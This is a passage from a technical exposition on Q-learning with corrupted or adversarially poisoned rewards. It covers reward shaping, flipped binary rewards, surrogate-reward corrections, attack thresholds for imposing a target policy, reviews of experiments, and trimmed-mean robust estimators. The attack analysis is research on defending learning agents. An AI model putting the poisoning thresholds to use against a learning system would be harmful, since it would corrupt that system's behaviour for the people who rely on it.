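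The third kind of harmless bias comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, study extra rewards of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called a potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

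After n steps, every term cancels with a neighbour except −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ), and the second of these tends to zero as n grows. The sum therefore depends only on the starting state, so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, and Q̃(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). A constant bias c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1−γ) everywhere.

The cancellation also explains a familiar failure of shaping. If a designer rewards the learner for moving towards a goal without penalizing it for moving away, the learner can collect reward forever by going in circles. When the shaping reward comes from a potential, the learner loses about as much by moving back as it gained by moving forward. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus published a similar result in 1975.

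Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other kind of additive reward may make the learned policy suboptimal unless we know more about the MDP. Other biases can still be harmless in a particular MDP, as the action-gap condition shows for small ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

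Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the learned policy, so we can subtract any constant from the bias before applying either bound. The best choice is the midpoint between the largest and smallest biases, which replaces 2‖Δ‖∞ with max Δ − min Δ. If γ = 0.99 and all biases lie between 99 and 101, the original condition requires action gaps above 20,200, while the improved one requires gaps above only 200.

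For a single known MDP there is an exact test. Huang and Zhu prove it for costs. In terms of rewards, Q-learning's limit makes a policy π the unique best choice if and only if, for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽπ(s′) < Ṽπ(s)

Here Ṽπ(s) is the return of π from s under the observed mean rewards. Under these rewards, leaving π for one step and then going back to it must give a lower return than staying with it. If the true optimal policy is unique, we can test whether a bias is harmless by setting π to that policy. We can also set π to any other policy to test whether the bias is enough to make Q-learning learn it instead.

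### Rewards flipped between 0 and 1

Many rewards are simple verdicts, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the source of the verdict is sometimes wrong. Suppose it reports the opposite of the genuine reward with probability e, always independently. R(s, a) is now the probability of a genuine 1, and the mean observed reward is

(1−e) R(s, a) + e [1 − R(s, a)] = e + (1−2e) R(s, a)

Flipping a binary reward with probability e is equivalent to replacing it, with probability 2e, by the result of a fair coin toss, since half of the tosses match the original reward. This is Huber contamination with ε = 2e, so the convergence theorem applies.

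When e is below 1/2, the formula multiplies the reward by a positive factor and adds a constant. In a task that never ends, Q-learning therefore converges to (1−2e)Q* + e/(1−γ), and the learned policy does not change. The action-gap condition alone would not be enough to show this, because with e = 0.4 and γ = 0.99 it requires gaps of up to 80, when no value exceeds 100.

The flips slow learning. At e = 0.4, every action gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the learner needs roughly 25 times as many samples to tell two actions apart. At e = 1/2 the rewards carry no information, and above 1/2 the learner learns the worst policy.

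When episodes can end, even a small flip rate may change the policy. No rewards arrive after the end, so the constant e is no longer the same for every policy: it pays the learner for each step it stays in the task. Suppose one action, finish, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and another, wait, gives 0 and changes nothing. The learner should finish at once. With γ = 0.9 the learned values are:

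| Flip rate | Learned value of finishing | Learned value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2 |

Waiting looks better once e exceeds (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is 9.1% here and falls to 0.99% with γ = 0.99. Above that threshold, the learner waits forever and its true return is 0. If the two possible rewards are 0 and −1, the constant is −e, which makes ending the episode early look too attractive instead.

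When an episode ends after n steps, the cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(end). This term is zero for every policy only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, but a constant bias corresponds to a nonzero potential there. If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless again, because every policy collects it equally often.

Flip rates that differ between actions can change the learned policy even in a continuing task. Suppose one action earns a 1 in 80% of cases and another in 70%, and both lead back to the same state. If the source flips 20% of the first action's rewards and none of the second's, the first action's observed mean is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the second action, at 0.7, looks better. Now suppose ones and zeros have different flip rates, but every action has the same pair of rates. If a 1 turns into a 0 with probability e₊ and a 0 into a 1 with probability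 e₋, a true mean of R becomes e₋ + (1−e₊−e₋)R, which preserves the policy of a continuing task as long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1.

### Correcting for known error rates

A learner that knows the flip rates can undo the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a "surrogate" reward whose mean is the genuine one. For rewards of 0 and 1 the replacement is

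surrogate reward = (observed reward − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

which solves the formula for the mean in reverse. With both flip rates at 10%, an observed 1 becomes 1.125 and an observed 0 becomes −0.125. A genuine 1 then yields 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a genuine 0 yields 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. In the example with finishing and waiting, this restores the correct values.

For rewards with M possible levels, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that level j appears as level k. If R is the vector of levels, the surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, provided C is invertible. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these surrogates converges to Q* under the usual step-size conditions. They use the proof by Jaakkola and colleagues, which applies because the mean surrogate reward equals the true reward.

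The correction increases the number of samples needed. Wang and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning that draws a batch of samples from a simulator in each phase. In their bound, the number of samples grows by at most a factor of order 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, the determinant det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the factor is about 1.6 when both rates are 10% and 25 when both are 40%. The surrogate rewards also vary at least as much as the genuine ones, and their variance grows without limit as e₊ + e₋ approaches 1. The learner can reduce this variance by using a weighted average of the observed and surrogate rewards, but some bias remains.

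In practice the learner rarely knows C. Wang and colleagues estimate it by taking a majority vote among the rewards observed for each state-action pair and counting how often the observations disagree with the vote. This works only if the genuine reward for each pair is always the same. If the genuine rewards are random, the estimate fails for the same reason every filter fails in the random version of the two-loop problem.

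The estimated flip rate doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the true flip rate in the finishing example is 10% and the learner assumes 8%. The mean surrogate rewards are then 0.976 for finishing and 0.024 for waiting, and the learner finishes at once. But a shared matrix can't correct the rewards in the example with unequal flip rates, because the learner would apply the same correction to both actions.

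Frequent errors can change the best policy in CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole. Each step earns 1 until the pole falls. If 70% of the rewards turn into −1, the mean observed reward is −0.4, so the best policy under the observed rewards is to drop the pole as soon as possible. At this error rate, Wang and colleagues measured an average score of about 57 for Q-learning, compared with 178 when it used surrogate rewards.

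*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards. It divides the range of rewards into equal intervals and uses a confusion matrix to give the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. The model includes perturbations that change the optimal policy.

All these corrections work only if the errors follow a stable pattern. Wang and colleagues cite Tom Everitt and others, who proved that any learner can be misled if nothing is known about the corruption.

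### Attacks that aim at a chosen policy

Huang and Zhu derive a region around the true costs within which an attacker's false costs can't make the learner adopt the attacker's target policy. Let D be the maximum-norm distance from Q* to the nearest Q-table that favours the target policy. If every false cost differs from the true one by less than (1−γ)D, Q-learning converges to a table less than D from Q*, so that table can't favour the target policy.

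We can calculate D from Q*. Each state has a gap in value between the best action and the target action. The attacker can close this gap while keeping the largest change to any single entry as small as possible by lowering the best action's value and raising the target action's value, each by half the gap. D is therefore half of the largest gap over all states, so a policy that is much worse than the optimal one in even a single state is hard to impose.

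Huang and Zhu caution that the sets of Q-tables that yield two different policies always touch, so if Q* lies close to a boundary, a tiny shift in its values can change the policy.

Their region applies to false costs that stay fixed for each state-action pair. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who knows the MDP, watches the learner's Q-table and can change every reward by up to b in either direction. The table may not converge under this attack, but they prove that every entry ends up within b/(1−γ) of Q*, up to an arbitrarily small margin, if the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

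The proof compares the attacked run with two hypothetical runs that follow the same path, one with b added to every genuine reward and the other with b subtracted. If all three start from the same table, the attacked table always stays between the other two, because a larger reward or next value never lowers an update. The two hypothetical runs are ordinary Q-learning with a constant bias, so they converge to Q* + b/(1−γ) and Q* − b/(1−γ).

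Zhang and colleagues use this bound to derive thresholds for b. They illustrate the thresholds on a five-state chain with γ = 0.9, where the learner moves left or right, loses 0.1 per move and receives 1 at the goal. The "shortfall" in the table is the largest amount by which the Q* value of the best target action falls below that of the best other action in any state the attacker cares about.

| Limit b on each change | Guaranteed outcome | Threshold in the chain |
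|---|---|---|
| Below (1−γ) × smallest action gap / 2 | The learner ends with the optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| Below (1−γ) × shortfall / 2 | The attacker can't enforce the whole target policy | 0.0069 |
| Above (1+γ) × shortfall / 2 | Some attack with fixed changes enforces it | 0.132 |
| Above a level with no general formula | An attack that reacts to the table enforces it quickly | 1 |

The first row is the action-gap condition with b in place of ‖Δ‖∞, so it holds even against an attacker who adapts at every step. The second row is Huang and Zhu's region for a target policy that specifies one action in every state. In that row, the learner doesn't converge to the target policy, but it may not converge to the optimal policy either.

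The third row holds because a reward bias of at most b is enough to make Q-learning converge to any Q-table within b/(1+γ) of Q*. The second and third thresholds differ by a factor of (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 19 in the chain. Between them, the theorems don't determine the outcome, but Huang and Zhu's exact test does for fixed reward changes. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, attacks with b = 0.1 succeeded, so reaching the third threshold is sufficient for an attack to succeed but not necessary.

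The last row concerns speed, which Zhang and colleagues measure by counting the steps at which the learner's preferred actions differ from the target. For attacks with fixed changes, their upper bound can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the learner has to reach every state-action pair through random exploration. For an attacker who reacts to the learner's Q-table, the bound grows only polynomially in environments such as grids, provided the target concerns few states and b is large enough.

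Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who controls the costs in only some states can impose the target policy, whatever the true costs in the other states are. The condition depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy. It fails, for example, if both actions in a state the attacker doesn't control lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. False costs elsewhere then affect both actions equally, so the true costs in that state determine which one the agent learns to prefer. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when attacks are possible in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

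Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions have much higher values than the others. This helps only if the gap in value grows relative to the limit on the attacker's changes. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes every gap ten times as large, but this doesn't help if the attacker can also make changes ten times as large.

Their attacker can change every reward by a limited amount, whereas a Huber adversary can change only a few rewards, but by any amount. If an adversary can change only a fraction ε of the rewards, each by at most b, no bias exceeds εb, and the learner ends with the optimal policy whenever εb is below the first threshold. In the chain with ε = 1%, changes of up to 0.69 are therefore harmless. Maity and Mitra's adversary has no limit on the size of its changes, so it can overcome any action gap.

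## What experiments with corrupted rewards have measured

An experimenter who programs both the environment and the attack knows the mean rewards, the transition probabilities, ε and the false rewards, so they can calculate Q̃ before running Q-learning. Some studies report the value error, while others report the return lost by acting on the learned values or count the steps on which the learner prefers the attacker's actions. A large value error doesn't imply any lost return, as the constant bias example showed.

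### Value errors in grid worlds

In an appendix to their 2026 conference paper, Maity and Mitra test asynchronous Q-learning on an artificial grid world with 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 and mean rewards between 0 and 10. The adversary subtracts 10,000 from the reward in 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of steps. In a larger grid world with 50 states, 20 actions, γ = 0.9 and mean rewards up to 20, the adversary subtracts 100,000. In their paper on batching, they use 100 states, 40 actions, γ = 0.5 and false rewards of −1,000,000, and also replace some of the observed next states with random ones. All these simulations measure value error, averaged over 50 or 100 runs.

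The results appear as curves, which the papers describe in words: ordinary Q-learning makes large errors, while the robust versions converge to a neighbourhood of Q*. The papers don't state final errors, but we can calculate where the curves for ordinary Q-learning should level off. The adversary attacks all state-action pairs alike, so the predicted error is ε times the size of the false reward, divided by 1−γ:

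| Grid world | Size of false reward | Predicted error at ε = 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% | Largest possible correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 states, γ = 0.7 | 10,000 | 33 | 167 | 333 | 33 |
| 50 states, γ = 0.9 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 100 states, γ = 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20 |

The false next states hardly affect the last row. Correct values in that grid world differ by at most 20, so at ε = 1%, false next states can move the limit by no more than about 0.2.

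Because the bias is the same for every state and action, none of these attacks changes the policy that Q-learning converges to, provided that no action ends the task. The simulations therefore support the claim that ordinary Q-learning gets the values badly wrong, but they can't show that it learns a bad policy.

The robust learner's error also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the 25-state grid world, a table of zeros is never more than 33 away from Q*, so an error is evidence of learning only if it is clearly below that. This matters most for the batched algorithm, which updates the table once per batch and uses an estimate of zero for any pair it hasn't visited in that batch. Maity and Mitra try batches of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps, but the grid world has 4,000 state-action pairs, so a batch of 1,000 steps leaves at least 3,000 of them unvisited. The condition in their theorem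 would require batches of more than 1.8 million steps here. These runs can show that the algorithm is stable under attack, but they don't test the accuracy that the theorem guarantees.

### A shifted limit or slow averaging

A large error after a finite run doesn't prove that the limit has moved. If false rewards of size C arrive with probability ε, the average of n rewards has a bias of about εC and a standard deviation of about C√(ε/n). Dividing one by the other gives

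noise ÷ bias ≈ 1/√(εn)

The size C cancels, and εn is the expected number of false rewards, so the noise falls to a tenth of the bias only after about 100 false rewards for the same state-action pair. In the 25-state grid world with ε = 0.1%, this takes 100,000 visits to each of the 250 pairs, or 25 million steps if the learner visits them equally often.

After 250,000 steps, each pair has received only one false reward on average. About 92 of the 250 pairs have received none, and about five have received four or more, which lowers their average reward by at least 40. Genuine mean rewards differ by at most 10, so a learner that averages its observations will favour actions that happen to have received no false rewards. Its policy at this point may be poor even though the policy it converges to is optimal. Any return lost at this stage comes only from noise that has not yet averaged out, whereas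 the value error comes from both the noise and the bias.

The most direct way to tell whether the limit has moved is to calculate Q̃ by value iteration, using the mean observed rewards, and plot the run's distances from both Q̃ and Q*. If the limit has moved and the run is long enough, the distance from Q̃ approaches zero while the distance from Q* levels off. In the 25-state grid world with ε = 1%, the distance from Q* levels off at 333. If both distances are still changing, the run is too short to tell. With a constant step size, the distance from Q̃ never reaches zero, but a smaller step size should reduce it.

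A control run can also separate bias from noise. If the false rewards are +10,000 and −10,000 equally often, they are as noisy as before but have almost no bias, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from noise. Averaging the tables from 100 runs before measuring the distance to Q* would remove most of the noise, though not the overestimation that the maximum causes in a noisy table. Averaging the errors from the 100 runs doesn't remove the noise, because errors are never negative and can't cancel.

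One simulation by Maity and Mitra comes close to such a control. It has no adversary, but the genuine rewards have heavy-tailed noise with a variance between 1 and 10. Ordinary Q-learning still does much worse than the robust version. Finite variance is enough for Q-learning to converge, so the error must come from the run's limited length or the step size. However, the noise has a mean of 1, and if Q* leaves this out, part of the error is a shift in the values Q-learning converges to.

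In another simulation, the false reward at step t is −10ᵗ. Ordinary Q-learning then does not converge, because the false rewards grow far faster than step sizes such as 1/t shrink. If the attack is implemented exactly as described, the false rewards after step 308 are also too large in magnitude for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent, so the resulting curve depends on how the program handles such numbers.

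### FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi

Maity and Mitra also corrupt rewards in three small, standard test games. Here the adversary falsifies the reward for only one kind of event, so the bias differs between actions and can change the policy. In FrozenLake, the learner crosses an 8×8 grid with holes and receives 1 for reaching the goal. In CliffWalking, it loses 1 per step and 100 for stepping off a cliff. In Taxi, it loses 1 per step and receives 20 for delivering a passenger to the right place.

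With probability 10%, 20% or 30%, the adversary replaces the reward for reaching the goal in FrozenLake, falling off the cliff in CliffWalking or delivering the passenger in Taxi. The false rewards are powers of ten, with a minus sign in FrozenLake and Taxi but not in CliffWalking. Their magnitudes go up to a billion in FrozenLake, 100,000 in CliffWalking and a million in Taxi. Training lasts 90,000 episodes in FrozenLake and 80,000 in each of the other two.

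With ε = 10%, the mean observed reward for the event under attack is:

| Game and event | Genuine mean reward | False reward of size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, reaching the goal | 1 | −0.1 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| CliffWalking, falling off the cliff | −100 | −89 | −80 | 10 |
| Taxi, delivering the passenger | 20 | 17 | 8 | −82 |

In FrozenLake, even the smallest false reward makes the goal look worse than wandering for zero reward, so the limiting policy avoids the goal. In CliffWalking, false rewards of 1,000 make the cliff attractive, but false rewards of 10 or 100 don't, even at ε = 30%. The adversary can mix sizes, and the largest rewards dominate the mean. If one false reward in a hundred is 100,000 and the rest are 10, their mean is above 1,000.

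The prediction for Taxi also depends on the discount factor. A learner that never delivers the passenger receives −1 per step, for a discounted total of −1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 this total is −10, so a learner whose expected reward for the delivery is −82 avoids it. With γ = 0.99 the total is −100, so the learner still delivers the passenger.

For FrozenLake, Maity and Mitra plot ‖Qπ − Q*‖∞, where Qπ holds the true action values of the policy the learner currently prefers. This measures lost return, so it can't exceed 1 in this game, even if the learned table is wrong by millions. If the learner avoids the goal, the measure should level off at γ, because an action that leads to a cell next to the goal is worth γ under the best policy and 0 under the learned one. They report that the robust version stays closer to the optimum than ordinary Q-learning.

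In the other two games, they periodically freeze the table and measure the return from following its preferred actions in an uncorrupted copy of the game. For Taxi, they do this every 100 training episodes, over 200 test episodes. They warn that training rewards are misleading, because a learner that keeps falling off the cliff can appear to collect high rewards. The best possible return in CliffWalking is about −13, so a score far below this in the uncorrupted game shows a real loss of return.

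Corruption fractions of 10% to 30% are well above 1/16 (6.25%), the limit in the guarantee that Maity and Mitra proved in 2024 for a synchronous learner with the same kind of filter. Good results for the robust learner at these fractions would therefore go beyond what that theorem guarantees.

### Earlier experiments with tables

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, studied how exploration affects a learner's resistance to attack. They used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the learner takes next instead of the value of the best action. The learner moved through 50 20×20 grids with obstacles and received a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. An adversary flipped the sign of the goal reward with probability p. They measured return and the number of attacks,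 averaged over ten runs per configuration.

The mean observed goal reward is (1−2p) times the true reward. When p is below 50%, this multiplies all mean rewards by the same positive number, so the best policy doesn't change. Yet when the attack began after 1,000 clean episodes, every policy was damaged at p = 30%, and all the learned policies were wrong above 40%.

The constant step size of 0.125 can explain the gap between theory and experiment. With p = 30%, the estimate for stepping onto a goal worth 1 fluctuates around 0.4, and three flips in a row push it below zero. With p = 40%, it fluctuates around 0.2, and two flips in a row are enough. The learner then avoids the goal and can correct the mistake only by exploring. A learner that didn't explore lost its policy at p = 30%. Those that explored a little partly recovered, but those that explored a lot did worse.

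Majadas and colleagues also tried reducing exploration steadily from 100% to zero over 5,000 episodes, with the attack present from the start. For p below 30%, the learner did almost as well as without an attack. At 30% and 40%, its policy deteriorated once exploration became rare, and at 50% and above it was lost in every episode. The adversary needed more than 1,000 false rewards to ruin some policies at p = 30%, but fewer than 400 at p = 70%, and the fewest when it attacked every time. This fits the calculation, because the mean reward is negative only above 50%, and below that the attacker depends on unlucky runs of flips.

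In simulations, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted the steps on which a learner deviated from the policy an attacker wanted to impose. The learner ran Q-learning for 100,000 steps with γ = 0.9, a constant step size of 0.9 and 10% random exploration. On the five-state chain, an attacker who made fixed changes of at most 0.2 took time to impose its policy, and the learner deviated from it on an average of 9,430 steps. The average fell to 30.4 steps when the attacker reacted to the Q-table and could change rewards by up to 1, and to 13 with the best attack they found.

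Part of this difference comes from the size of the changes, because reacting to the table gave no advantage when the limit was 0.1. In a separate comparison, both kinds of attacker had a limit of 2, and the chain ranged from 3 to 12 states. As the chain got longer, the number of deviating steps grew roughly exponentially for fixed changes but only linearly for the attacker who reacted to the table.

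The delay in these results comes mainly from waiting for the learner to explore the far end of the chain, not from slow averaging. Rewards and moves in the chain are deterministic, so when the changes to rewards are fixed, there is no noise to average out, and Q-learning converges to Q̃ even with a constant step size. The large step size helps the attacker who reacts to the table, because a single update with a false reward replaces 90% of an entry. With a step size of 0.01, the same immediate effect would take a change 90 times as large.

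### Neural networks and recorded data

Experiments with neural networks mostly measure return, and many have had more reassuring results. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, trained learners on fixed sets of recorded transitions from simulated robots, after adding random noise to 30% of the transitions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) held up well when the noise affected rewards, but not when it affected next states. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, lost an average of only 0.4% of its performance across the types of corruption. IQL also imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values, and Yang and colleagues identify this imitation as the main reason for its robustness.

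A proven bound on IQL's loss includes a corruption term proportional to √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of transitions. As N grows, this term vanishes only if ζ grows more slowly than N. If 30% of the data is corrupted by a fixed amount, ζ grows in proportion to N and the term does not shrink.

Later studies enlarge the false rewards. *ADG* (2025) multiplies their range by 30, on the grounds that learners trained on recorded data tend to resist small random errors in rewards. It draws each false reward uniformly from between −30α and 30α, where α sets the scale of the attack. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same rule to recorded rewards and to those the learner collects afterwards.

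These false rewards have mean zero, so if they replace a share η of all rewards, the mean observed reward is (1−η)R and the best policy is unchanged. Multiplying their range by 30 makes the data noisier but doesn't favour any wrong action. Resistance to such attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an adversary who lowers the rewards of good actions and raises those of bad ones. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of the data and includes an attack that combines false rewards with false observations and actions, so a loss of return under that attack can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

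Targeted attacks do more damage. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) corrupted rewards in only a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learner's algorithm or the environment's dynamics. The attacks made several widely used algorithms learn poor policies in control tasks and robot simulations. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table.

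Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN that had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole for the full 200 steps. A simple attack subtracts 1.1 from every reward, which turns the +1 for each step into −0.1, so dropping the pole early earns the highest total reward. An attack that adapted to the network lowered performance much faster than the simple one. Only the last layer of the network kept learning, so the experiment is a limited test of how a full network responds.

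The convergence theorem doesn't cover any of these networks. In a table, the learner can change one entry without changing the others, and the Bellman operator always brings two tables closer. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so fitting it to a new target in one state also changes its values elsewhere. This fitting step can increase the largest difference between two sets of values by more than the operator reduces it. The combined update may then have several fixed points or none, and the experimenter can no longer use Q̃ to predict where the network will end up.

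## Updates whose error does not grow with the size of the corruption

Ordinary Q-learning puts each observed reward into one update and then discards it. The learner has nothing to compare the reward with, so a false reward of −1,000,000 enters the update at full size. Maity and Mitra instead keep all the rewards seen so far for each state-action pair and estimate their mean by a method that a few extreme values can't distort. The estimate, written r̃ₜ(s, a), replaces the latest reward in the update:

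Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [ r̃ₜ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qₜ(s′, a′) ]

The learner still uses a single sampled next state s′, whose noise averages out as before. If the error in r̃ₜ settles at no more than b for every state-action pair, the learned values end up within b/(1−γ) of Q*, as they do when the reward bias is at most b. The remaining problem is to make b small when an adversary controls some of the rewards.

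### A trimmed mean on twenty rewards

The estimator comes from Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson (2021), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*. It takes M observations and a share ζ, and has four steps:

1. Split the observations into two equal halves.
2. Sort the first half. The values at positions ζM/2 and (1−ζ)M/2 in the sorted list are the lower and upper cut-offs.
3. In the second half, raise every value below the lower cut-off to that cut-off, and lower every value above the upper cut-off to that one.
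4. Average the second half.

Suppose an action has a true mean reward of 5, and an adversary has replaced two of its twenty rewards with 1,000:

First half: 4, 6, 5, 1000, 3, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5

Second half: 5, 2, 6, 4, 1000, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5

The sorted first half is 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 1000. With ζ = 0.2, the cut-offs are its second and eighth values, 4 and 6. The second half becomes 5, 4, 6, 4, 6, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5, and its average, the trimmed mean, is 5.1. The plain average of all twenty rewards is about 104. If the adversary had used 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the plain average would be about 100,000 and the trimmed mean would still be 5.1.

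Despite its name, this trimmed mean replaces each extreme value with the nearest cut-off instead of dropping it. Splitting the data keeps the cut-offs independent of the genuine rewards in the average, which makes the error easier to analyse.

The method fails if too many of the rewards in the first half are false. With three values of 1,000 among the ten, the eighth value in the sorted list would itself be 1,000, and the false reward in the second half would pass through unchanged. The share ζ therefore has to be well above ε. The formula that Maity and Mitra use is

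ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M

where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. The second term allows for chance variation in small samples. Since ζ must stay below one half for the lower cut-off to lie below the upper one, ε must be below 1/16. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula also requires just over 250 observations, so the value of 0.2 for twenty rewards is only an illustration.

If the genuine rewards have standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the trimmed mean is at most

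C σ ( √ε + √( log(4/δ) / M ) )

where C is a fixed constant. The second term vanishes as the learner collects more rewards. The first one remains, but it doesn't contain the size of the false rewards.

The √ε comes from the distance between the cut-offs and the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ζ of the genuine rewards can lie more than σ/√ζ from their mean. If ζ is a fixed multiple of ε, the cut-offs are within a distance of order σ/√ε of that mean. False rewards beyond the cut-offs are moved to them, so a share ε of false rewards shifts the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Moving genuine rewards to the cut-offs adds an error of the same order.

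That second source of error is present even without an adversary. An example is the action that pays 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. If the learner sets ε to 1%, then ζ is above 8%, so both cut-offs are 0 in a large sample and the estimated mean is 0 instead of 1. Since σ is almost 10, this error of 1 is almost exactly σ√ε. Ordinary Q-learning would estimate this action's mean correctly if nobody tampered with its rewards.

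### Why the proof needs a threshold

The trimmed mean's guarantee doesn't cover every run. In the rare runs where it fails, false rewards may set a cut-off and make the estimate as large as the adversary likes. In their 2024 algorithm, Maity and Mitra therefore limit the estimate as well. If no genuine reward exceeds r̄ in absolute value, the limit after the first few dozen rounds is

Gₜ = r̄ + C r̄ ( √( log(4/δ₁) / t ) + √ε )

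and before that it is 2r̄. The algorithm replaces any estimate above Gₜ with Gₜ, and any estimate below −Gₜ with −Gₜ. The failure probability δ₁ for a single estimate is δ divided by twice the number of state-action pairs times the number of rounds T. It has to be this small because the proof requires all the estimates in a run to be accurate at once.

The proof needs the limit to control the noise from the next state. This noise has mean zero, and Maity and Mitra use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to show that its weighted sum is unlikely to be large. But the inequality applies only if a fixed bound holds for every term in every run. The size of the noise depends on the entries of the table, which contain all the earlier reward estimates. Without the limit, a single failed estimate could make later noise terms arbitrarily large.

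With the limit in place, no reward estimate ever exceeds 3Cr̄ in absolute value. If every entry of the table is at most B = 3Cr̄/(1−γ), then after the next update every entry is at most

(1 − α) B + α (3Cr̄ + γB) = B

because 3Cr̄ = (1−γ)B. The table starts at zero, so its entries never exceed B, and no noise term exceeds 2γB.

A limit that is too low distorts accurate estimates, and one that is too high makes the bound on the noise useless. Maity and Mitra set the limit at r̄ plus the trimmed mean's own error bound, so an estimate within that error bound never reaches it. In most runs the limit therefore has no effect after the early rounds, and the learner would end with the same table without it.

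With 250 state-action pairs, a million rounds, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, the theorem for the trimmed mean formally applies after 49 rounds, but ζ doesn't fall below one half until about round 1,400. Until then, the formula gives no usable cut-offs, so a programmer needs another rule. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra acknowledge that the formula only works if ζ is a fraction, which they treat as an implicit assumption.

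### The synchronous bound

For the synchronous algorithm, Maity and Mitra prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error ‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ after T rounds is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Initial error:** ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞ / T
- **Sampling noise:** of order r̄ / ( (1−γ)^(5/2) √T ), up to logarithmic factors
- **Corruption:** of order r̄√ε / (1−γ)

The theorem holds for ε below 1/16 and a constant step size of log T/((1−γ)T), even against the strong adversary. The noise term matches the rate of ordinary Q-learning without corruption. The corruption term is the effective horizon times the error in the reward estimates, which is of order r̄√ε. If genuine rewards have no upper limit, the same bound holds with r̄ as the larger of the bounds on the rewards' means and standard deviations.

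For ordinary Q-learning with a fixed Huber adversary, the corresponding error is at most ε times the largest distance between a false mean and a true one, divided by 1−γ. For the robust algorithm, the bound is a multiple of r̄√ε/(1−γ). This guarantee is better when the false rewards are large, but it can be worse when they are small. For example, with ε = 1% and false rewards one standard deviation σ from the true mean, ordinary Q-learning has a reward bias of 0.01σ, compared with σ√ε = 0.1σ.

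### One state-action pair at a time

In the asynchronous form, the learner receives a reward only for the pair it has just visited, so the number of rewards recorded for each pair is random. Maity and Mitra first analyse a simplified version, in which the learner's state at each step is an independent draw from the long-run distribution of states. Let λ be the long-run share of steps that the learner spends on its rarest state-action pair. Their algorithm treats all reward estimates as zero until every pair is likely to have enough visits. With 250 equally frequent pairs, a million steps and δ = 5%, their formula gives a waiting period of about 343,000 steps. After that, the algorithm sets any estimate beyond the threshold to zero instead of moving it to the threshold.

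The number of false rewards in each record is random too, so their share may exceed ε. Maity and Mitra allow for this by running the trimmed mean with a corruption fraction of one and a half times ε, plus a margin that shrinks as the record grows. This makes ζ at least 12ε, so the cut-offs make sense only if ε is below 1/24, or about 4%, although the paper defines its model for any ε below one half.

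If σ bounds the standard deviation of the genuine rewards, the corruption term in the asynchronous bound is of order

σ√ε / ( λ(1−γ) )

With 250 equally frequent pairs, this is 250 times the corresponding term for the synchronous algorithm. The noise term also grows, by a factor of 1/λ^(3/2).

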